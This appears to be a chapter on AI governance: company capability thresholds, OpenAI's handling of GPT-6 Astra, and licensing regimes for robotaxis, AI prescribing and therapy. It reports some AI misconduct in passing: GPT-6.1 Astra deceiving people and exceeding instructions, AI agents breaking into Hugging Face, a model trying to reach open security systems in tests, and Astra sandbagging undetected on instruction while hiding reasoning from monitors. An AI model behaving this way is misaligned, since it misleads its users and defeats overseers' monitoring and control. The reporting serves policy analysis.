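Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but says high demand is already slowing reviews. In the meantime, it gives applicants a lower tier of access if they qualify for one, which makes the delay less harmful. For example, a hospital's security team could start analysing malware while it waited for permission to write exploits.

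Tiers also save reviewers' time, because most defenders don't need the most dangerous abilities. Approving intermediaries can save more, because one company can serve many customers. OpenAI lets companies such as Cisco, CrowdStrike and IBM build its models into security products and services. Anthropic reviews each such service separately and does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model. Without that restriction, a criminal rejected by Anthropic could prompt the model as a customer of an approved company.

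## What do capability thresholds in company safety policies trigger?

A developer that can screen requests and vet users still has to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need those controls. The largest AI companies have written policies that partly decide this in advance. In each policy, the company names a dangerous ability, promises to test new models for it, and lists the safeguards required if a model has it. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which those safeguards become mandatory.

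One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a known biological or chemical weapon. If it could, Anthropic must run classifiers that block this help, limit exemptions to trusted users, and protect the model's weights from theft. Anthropic can release a model below the threshold without these protections.

These policies combine granular and binary control. The safeguards differ by risk, so a model that crosses only the biology threshold needs biology classifiers, which accountants who use the model may never notice. But the company can't release the model to anyone, including accountants, until those classifiers are ready.

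In the earlier worked example, a developer that bore only a tenth of its model's harm did better by leaving exploits open than by gating them. If the developer's own policy forbids an ungated release, the developer must either build the gate or not release the model, so it builds the gate. This works only if the developer can't drop the policy when it becomes inconvenient.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

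Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on laboratory safety levels for handling dangerous germs. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 was for the language models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic also promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

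The company has revised the policy eight times since. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers all of the revisions:

| Version | Main change | If safeguards are inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Safety levels for whole models | Pause training |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Separate thresholds for separate abilities | Don't train or deploy |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New thresholds for state weapons programmes and AI research | Unchanged |
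| 2.2, May 2025 | Less protection required against insiders | Unchanged |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Complete rewrite, with public goals and risk reports | Promise to delay only in certain competitive situations |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold | Unchanged, but explicit that Anthropic may pause in other cases |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Trustees can request outside reviews | Unchanged |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised threshold for new kinds of weapon | Unchanged |
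| 3.4, July 2026 | Revised AI research threshold | Unchanged |

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy was much more granular. A safety level had been a label for a whole model, but now it was a set of safeguards that a particular ability could trigger. The new version also let Anthropic apply different safeguards to trusted users, which allowed for the vetted access it later offered.

Anthropic first used ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers and tighter security, when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons, as it had for every earlier model, though it hadn't concluded that Opus 4 had crossed it. The safeguards blocked a narrow set of weapons questions. Anthropic had prepared them before it needed them, so the condition on release had little effect on most users.

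Eight days earlier, however, version 2.2 had relaxed one of the ASL-3 requirements. Until then, Anthropic had to protect the weights against every insider except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Version 2.2 extended that exception to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using a jailbroken model, rather than theft by the few employees capable of it. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement just before having to meet it.

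### What replaced the promise to pause

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the February 2026 rewrite as the policy's most significant update yet. The old policy would have required Anthropic to stop if it couldn't keep its own models' risk acceptable, whatever other companies did. Anthropic now thinks such a pause could make the world less safe, because if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

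The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ widely. For AI that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic thinks developers should make it unlikely that even well-funded attackers could steal the weights or reliably jailbreak the model. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing ASL-3 protections to more uses and share the most worrying routes to a weapon with policymakers.

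Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are as good.

If a rival instead has an equally capable model with poor safeguards, neither promise applies, even though Anthropic thought this situation likely enough to rewrite its policy for it. The company says it would still strongly consider pausing in cases the promises don't cover.

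The AI research threshold is hard to define precisely. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better methods together improve AI ninefold in a normal year, so doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one, an improvement of about 81-fold.

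Under the July revision, AI tools that only offset a slowdown in human research do not cross the threshold. Suppose human researchers alone would now manage only a threefold improvement a year, because progress had become harder, but AI tools keep the total at ninefold. The tools have doubled the pace, since human researchers would need two years to make a ninefold improvement, but the overall trend is steady. Anthropic excludes this case because it thinks the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration. Its models could therefore account for half of AI progress without triggering the threshold.

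The policy's other two thresholds concern known weapons and AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them. None of the four covers cybersecurity, although that was the reason Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

OpenAI first published its safety policy in December 2023 and replaced it with *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The new version sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three kinds of ability, including cybersecurity. Under this policy, OpenAI can't deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently" reduce the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, because an AI that can break into well-defended systems could do harm from inside the laboratory.

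Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The table uses the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025:

| Risk | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Helps people with basic training make a known weapon | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or makes one without human help | Helps groups with low or medium resources cause severe harm (includes nuclear and radiological weapons) |
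| Cyberattacks | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or plans and runs new kinds of attack, without human help | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause severe extra harm |
| AI research | Equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or replaces any team of Google's AI researchers at similar cost |
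| Manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | Systematically changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings |
| Required safeguards | Protection against misuse before release, and secure weights | Protection during development too | An approved safety case before general release, and security that rises with the threshold |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind also has provisional levels for models that could evade human oversight, and proposes to monitor those models' written reasoning.

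Many of these definitions leave a lot to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent critique, objects that the High threshold for cyberattacks depends on automation, although AI could make human hackers far more effective before it automated their work. It also says the framework sets no clear standard for how much assurance the misuse safeguards must give. But it treats misuse of hosted models as a relatively minor danger, because developers would probably notice small attacks and withdraw the model before large ones.

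The 2025 revision also loosened OpenAI's policy. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a high-risk one with suitable precautions. This change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. More importantly, OpenAI would now consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

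OpenAI also dropped persuasion as a tracked risk and chose to handle it through usage rules and monitoring. In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that persuasion partly needs a response from society but says this is no reason to stop tracking it.

### How OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first used its Critical threshold in practice in 2026. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests and expert judgement.

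OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that fell short of new security controls, which included isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection of the weights. It also began to monitor Astra whenever the model could use tools. The April 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. Continuing was therefore within the rules only if the new controls were good enough, which OpenAI itself judged.

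OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed a larger slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. Its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

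OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview had scored 57.2. Because Astra might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test, and it discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it also found a way to run commands on a computer after a well-protected browser opened a single file.

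The safeguards had to cover misuse by criminals and attacks that Astra itself might make without permission. In OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then gave both models extremely hard or impossible tasks and left nearby security systems open to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never tried.

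The public release followed on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that some organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, got the model first, and that paying ChatGPT users and software developers were due to get it within days. Only a small group of testers got the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, and Daybreak Blue users were to get them next. OpenAI warned everyone else that safety checks might sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

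The highest danger rating in OpenAI's policy therefore led to 27 days of extra work and a restriction on one group of abilities. People who wanted Astra for unrestricted tasks, such as drafting contracts, waited a few extra weeks at most. OpenAI didn't disclose its original planned release date, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 27 days was a delay.

### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

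OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). That made its failures more serious, because a person who leaves an AI to work alone has fewer chances to catch it exceeding its instructions.

A binary decision made sense here because deception can appear in any task, from fixing code to booking a flight. OpenAI had no single subject to block, as it did with GPT-6 Astra, whose most dangerous abilities belonged to one subject. Withholding the other model also affected users less than it might have, because they could still use GPT-6 Astra.

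But OpenAI rejected the model because of how it behaved, not because it had reached a capability threshold in one of the three areas that the Preparedness Framework tracks.

### Do the thresholds bind?

Companies have given up time and money for safety. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the Astra delay may be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model over cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI held back a large training run until 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments in September.

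It's less clear that the thresholds caused the delays. OpenAI attributes the two-week training pause to the incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which didn't involve Astra. The Critical rating added stricter security and monitoring, but the break-in did at least as much to slow the company down. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment tests. So there is better evidence that OpenAI will stop when it is worried than that a written threshold will make it stop when it would rather continue.

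Anthropic has also changed several requirements as its models came closer to them. Its first policy treated an AI's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic decided that the level of ability it had chosen wasn't dangerous enough for that, and made it a trigger for further tests instead. It changed the insider requirement in May 2025. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out that new models had crossed the lower of its two AI research thresholds, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It replaced the policy two weeks later.

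Each change had a plausible reason, and people who write thresholds years ahead will get some of them wrong. Anthropic also did more than its rules required when it published a report on Claude Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage, even though it had decided that the model had not crossed this lower threshold. Still, all the changes named here made the requirements easier to meet. If the company were only correcting random mistakes, some of its early thresholds should have turned out too lenient. Anthropic did add thresholds in 2025, so the record isn't entirely one-sided.

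The person who led the rewrite defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post says that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. It accepts that people easily got the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic's staff had never described the policy as conditional on other companies, and called the change "massive". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments.

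The critics have the stronger argument about the original promise, because people can reasonably rely on a promise until it changes, even if they were warned that it might. But the new policy is a more accurate guide to what Anthropic will do, and governments that know a company won't pause alone can plan for that.

Competition weakens both companies' policies. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival has released a similar model, and Anthropic's promises to delay depend on what rivals are doing. Each company could therefore cite the other as a reason to go ahead. In August, however, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough to continue.

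### Tests that can't rule a danger out

A threshold also depends on tests that can detect the ability. Suppose a model can complete a step towards a weapon in 10% of its attempts. A test with one attempt will probably miss this, but ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one success. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low.

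Companies can deal with some of the uncertainty by applying stricter controls before they have proof that a model needs them, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did with Astra. If OpenAI had waited for a confirmed rating, its stricter controls would have started 25 days later.

It is harder to know when the safeguards are good enough. Astra attempted no break-ins in testing, which is encouraging, but if OpenAI had run 100 such tests, the true rate could still have been as high as about 3%. In an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, and pointed to signs that the model can sometimes tell when it is being tested.

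A capable model might hide what it can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers told Astra to do badly on a test, it could do so without the monitors noticing. It was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the monitors rely on. Nobody has shown that Astra does badly on tests deliberately without being told to, and OpenAI did find its dangerous abilities. But a future model that concealed an ability would be classified as below the threshold, and would not trigger the required safeguards.

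Companies also judge their own risk assessments. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether an assessment is adequate. The board and a separate group of trustees must approve it only if the company's case relies heavily on rivals posing similar risks. An outside review is required only when a report on a model that can automate AI research leaves out important information, or when the trustees ask for one. A different outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

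A group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. In November the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work on site to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. That should make its evidence more trustworthy, particularly if the assessors can publish unfavourable findings.

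OpenAI is also moving safety decisions earlier, into training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, proposes requiring developers to document the safety of any leading model before continuing its reinforcement learning. Such a rule would have covered the Hugging Face incident better than a rule about release, since the harm came from a model that OpenAI was testing internally. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term goal, because AI abilities are less predictable than the behaviour of an aircraft or a nuclear reactor.

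### What the law requires

The companies wrote these policies voluntarily, but laws now require parts of them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does in response, and how it secures the model's weights. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

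Under California law, a company that publishes a threshold in its safety framework and then ignores it can now face a penalty, which was not true in 2023. But the law leaves the choice of threshold largely to the company, which may weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic addresses the law in separate compliance documents, and its broader scaling policy remains voluntary.

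The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they meet their legal duties under the AI Act. For the most capable models, they must define measurable levels of risk, say in advance what would make a risk acceptable, and give regulators a report before release. If the remaining risk isn't acceptable, they must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back. The company still proposes the standard, but the European Commission can question it. The Commission can also fine companies that breach the Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

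The code also names four risks that every signatory must assess, so a company can't drop one by revising its own policy. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the California law and the European code. It has risk levels for cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is close to the persuasion risk that OpenAI removed from its Preparedness Framework 13 months earlier.

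## How does licensing by domain work where it has been tried?

Under a licensing system, an outside regulator decides whether a company meets the requirements. A company that writes its own safety policy decides for itself whether its model complies, and can rewrite the policy later. A licence applicant has to prove its case before it starts, so inconclusive evidence means no permission. The regulator can also withdraw permission afterwards, either completely or for one part of what the company does.

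Most licences that now apply to AI cover a domain, such as driving or medicine, rather than a particular model. Regulators have long experience of the harms in these domains, and they can easily find the companies involved, such as robotaxi firms, whose cars are visible on public roads.

### Driverless cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means operating outside a test programme. Companies must test with a safety driver before they test without one, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*, which dates the current rules to April 2026. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a robotaxi company may charge passengers.

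California DMV's *Order to Adopt* sets the requirements for a permit to deploy autonomous vehicles. For an ordinary car, a company must complete at least 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads, across the conditions in which it plans to operate. It must also submit a safety case, which the DMV may ask outside experts to review. The DMV approves the application only if the testing convinces it that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death.

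The test miles alone can't prove much. If human drivers have about four injury crashes per million miles, a system that drove equally well would have an 82% chance of finishing the test without one, and a system five times as dangerous would have a 37% chance. The DMV therefore has to rely on the safety case and on reports of smaller failures, such as sudden braking or cars that stop and block the road.

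The permit is granular. The company states where, on what kinds of road and in what weather its cars can drive themselves, and certifies that they can't do so outside those conditions. It needs new approval to enter a new area, use a new type of road, change its operating hours or raise its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. Each new approval requires another 25,000 test miles.

The DMV can also restrict a permit by cutting the number of cars, excluding a type of road, shortening the hours or requiring a person in each vehicle. It can do this immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The company can get a hearing within 21 days of asking for one, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

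### The order that took Waymo off freeways

On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from driverless operation on the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers holding back traffic. The restriction covers Waymo's driverless testing permit as well as its deployment permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), so Waymo can't run driverless tests on freeways either.

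Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions in the construction zone (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It still stopped freeway rides everywhere it had offered them, which was five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, as Fortune reported in November.

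Removing those city rides as well could have made the roads more dangerous. Waymo calculates that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. If human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, moving Waymo's passengers into human-driven cars would add about 3.3 injury crashes per million miles.

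Waymo produced the 82% figure itself. Its safety researchers describe their method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covers an earlier 56.7 million miles. They compared the crashes that Waymo must report to the federal government with police records of crashes by human drivers in the same areas, adjusting for minor crashes that people never report. They counted every crash that involved a Waymo car, whoever caused it. With so many miles, luck can explain very little of the gap. The adjustments are more open to question, because the researchers had to estimate how many human crashes go unreported and how the roads Waymo uses differ from the average.

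The 2025 study also compared only driving on ordinary streets. Even a good average on those streets doesn't show that a road crew on a freeway is safe, so the DMV's order and Waymo's figures are compatible.

A narrow restriction can fail, though. The DMV had already imposed restrictions after Waymo cars drove into construction zones in May, and the cars did it again in November. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the ban was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in the state in 2026. To resume them, Waymo has to show the DMV that it has fixed the problem.

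The DMV treated Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, much more severely. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The DMV suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it concluded Cruise had misrepresented what happened. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business about a year later. Suspending all the permits made sense in that case because the DMV depends on a company's own reports to decide which parts of its service are safe.

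### Prescription renewals in Utah

State and federal law bar AI programs from handling prescriptions, but Utah waived its own requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah calls its waivers "regulatory mitigation" and stresses that they are neither licences nor endorsements, but in practice they work like short, conditional licences. Each covers one company, one product and one set of tasks for up to 12 months, and Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the state can end any of them at any time, for any reason.

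The first prescribing pilot, run by the start-up Doctronic, began around the end of 2025. Its AI could renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, by National Law Review's count. It could not prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew prescriptions for controlled substances.

Oversight loosens in three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each one soon afterwards, and in the third, doctors check a random sample. Doctronic originally needed 250 renewals in total to reach the second phase, but the state later required 250 in each group of medications. Under the old rule, hundreds of renewals for common blood pressure pills could have qualified a psychiatric drug for the second phase even if the AI had hardly ever renewed it. The state also dropped two drugs from the list, the sedative butalbital and the heart drug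 flecainide.

Supporters of Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals hoped it would save patients time and money, especially in rural areas with few doctors, as Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without proper physician oversight put patients at risk. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, arguing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal.

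That was a good answer for the first phase, but the board was mainly concerned about what would follow. After about three months, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, though outside testers had found possible weaknesses to deliberate misuse. The state had no robust evidence of benefits yet, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Much benefit would have been surprising so early, because an AI saves a doctor little time when the doctor must approve its every decision.

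### The acne pilot and rare harms

In October 2026 Utah let an AI from Nolla Health start new treatments as well. Adults with mild to moderate acne pay $4.99 a month, answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. The AI can prescribe only low-risk creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that causes birth defects. It must turn away or refer some patients, including those who are pregnant or have severe acne.

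ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the stages:

| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two approve every prescription in advance | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | No number given | One reviews a 10% sample each month, plus all side effects and referrals | None given |

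To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. A serious failure sends every prescription back to advance review.

These numbers are large enough to reveal common mistakes. If physicians really agreed with the AI only 90% of the time, it would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement over 100 cases. But they are far too small to reveal a rare harm. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as roughly the next 500 patients, which would make 600 in total. Even with that more generous figure, the chance of seeing at least one case is low for anything rarer than about one patient in 1,000:

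| Patients | Harm to 1 in 100 | Harm to 1 in 1,000 | Harm to 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 600 | Over 99% | 45% | 6% |
| 3,000 | Over 99% | 95% | 26% |

A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 would have a 55% chance of not appearing in the 600 patients treated before the third stage. Even if none of them suffered serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be about one in 200. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Such tests can reveal bad recommendations, but not what happens when patients hide a pregnancy, misread the instructions or react badly to a cream.

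In the third stage, a single bad prescription has only a 10% chance of being included in the monthly sample. Physicians will see it if the patient reports a side effect, but many patients may stop using the cream without reporting it.

This is acceptable for acne creams because doctors have prescribed them for decades and know their rare side effects. The short drug list is the main safeguard against serious harm, and the staged review mostly tests whether the AI chooses sensibly from it. The same 600 patients would be weak evidence for an AI that prescribed blood thinners, where one wrong choice can kill. Utah's AI office says it requires more evidence as the possible harm grows, and it has kept emergency care and controlled substances out of the prescribing pilots.

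Someone also has to be responsible when the AI is wrong. Every prescription goes out under a licensed physician's name, and the company must carry malpractice insurance or insure itself. Nolla's contract (Utah Department of Commerce, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm.

### Illinois bans AI therapy

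In August 2025 Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork, such as scheduling and notes, and to draft treatment plans that they then review and approve. They may not let it make treatment decisions or talk to clients therapeutically. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

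Illinois has no equivalent of Utah's trial period, so a company with good evidence can't apply for an exception. At least one product, a chatbot called Therabot, has had promising results. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues gave 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders either four weeks with Therabot or a place on a waiting list. Among depressed participants, symptoms of depression fell by about half on average with the chatbot, considerably more than on the waiting list. But the researchers monitored the conversations and could step in, and 210 people are too few to detect a rare disaster such as a chatbot encouraging a suicide.

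The case for a ban is stronger in therapy than in acne treatment, because a regulator can limit an acne AI to a few creams but can't write an equally short list of safe things to say to someone in despair. However, the Illinois Act mostly doesn't cover general chatbots that aren't advertised as therapy, and many people discuss their problems with these. An Illinois resident may therefore lose access to a specialised tool that clinicians helped design and use a general chatbot instead.

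The same year, Utah passed a law that permits mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and limits what they may do with personal information. This preserves more of the benefit, but disclosure does little for users who know they are talking to a machine and follow its bad advice anyway.

### The European Union's tiers

The EU's AI Act sorts uses across the whole economy by risk, and adds separate duties for the developers of general-purpose models. A hospital could use one model in ways that fall into several tiers:

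| Tier | Example | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Reading nurses' emotions from their faces to judge their work | Banned, with narrow exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk | Deciding which emergency patients to treat first | Risk management, records and human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| Transparency duties | Answering patients' questions in a chat window | Tell people that they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 |
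| Minimal risk | Planning the canteen menu | No specific duties | – |
| General-purpose models | Developing the model itself | Documentation, plus risk assessment for the most capable | 2 August 2025 |

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the December 2027 date. The rules for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, will start on 2 August 2028. The postponed rules are the part of the Act that most resembles licensing, so there is almost no evidence yet on how well they work.

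Even when the high-risk rules start, most of the listed uses, such as ranking job applicants or scoring people for credit, won't need the advance approval that a California licence requires. The company will check its own system against the requirements, declare that it complies and register it. Regulators can inspect these systems later and order them off the market. An outside body must approve certain products, including many medical devices.

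### Where classification by use breaks down

Under the Act, whether a system is high-risk depends largely on the intended purpose its provider defines. This works for software that only ranks job applicants. But a general-purpose model has no single purpose, and its developer may never learn that a small business has pasted 50 applications into a chat and asked for the best five.

A business that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use the developer did not intend can legally become the provider and take on the provider's duties. It must then document and manage the risks of a model that it didn't train and can't inspect. The developer knows far more about the model but can largely avoid these duties by excluding high-risk uses in its terms. This is partly why the EU added duties for general-purpose models, which were not in the Commission's first draft in 2021. The code of practice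 described earlier sets out these duties in detail for the most capable models.

Classification by use works better against mistakes and unfair treatment by legitimate organisations than against deliberate misuse, because a thief who wants a working exploit won't register as a high-risk deployer.

### Proposals to license dangerous capabilities

An alternative is to license the model itself before anyone uses it. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for a new agency that would license AI above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Two months later Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made a detailed case for regulation in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023).

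"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" gives three reasons why rules on use would not be enough for the most capable models. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release. Developers can't reliably stop a deployed model from causing harm. Once somebody publishes, steals or copies a model, its abilities spread quickly. The paper proposes safety standards, a duty to register models and report on them, and a regulator with the power to enforce these rules. Its strictest enforcement option is to require a licence to deploy such a model, or even to train one.

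A regulator could license capabilities granularly, for example by approving a model for general use but requiring vetting for exploit writing. This would in effect turn the companies' trusted-access programmes into law. If the regulator can only approve or refuse a training run, it has to make a binary decision when it knows least about the resulting model.

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Fast AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that governments should regulate what people do with models, because limits on development would concentrate a very powerful technology in a few companies and governments and shut out the open research that helps society defend itself. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan argued that training costs were falling so quickly that a regulator could not keep up with everyone able to build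 a capable model.

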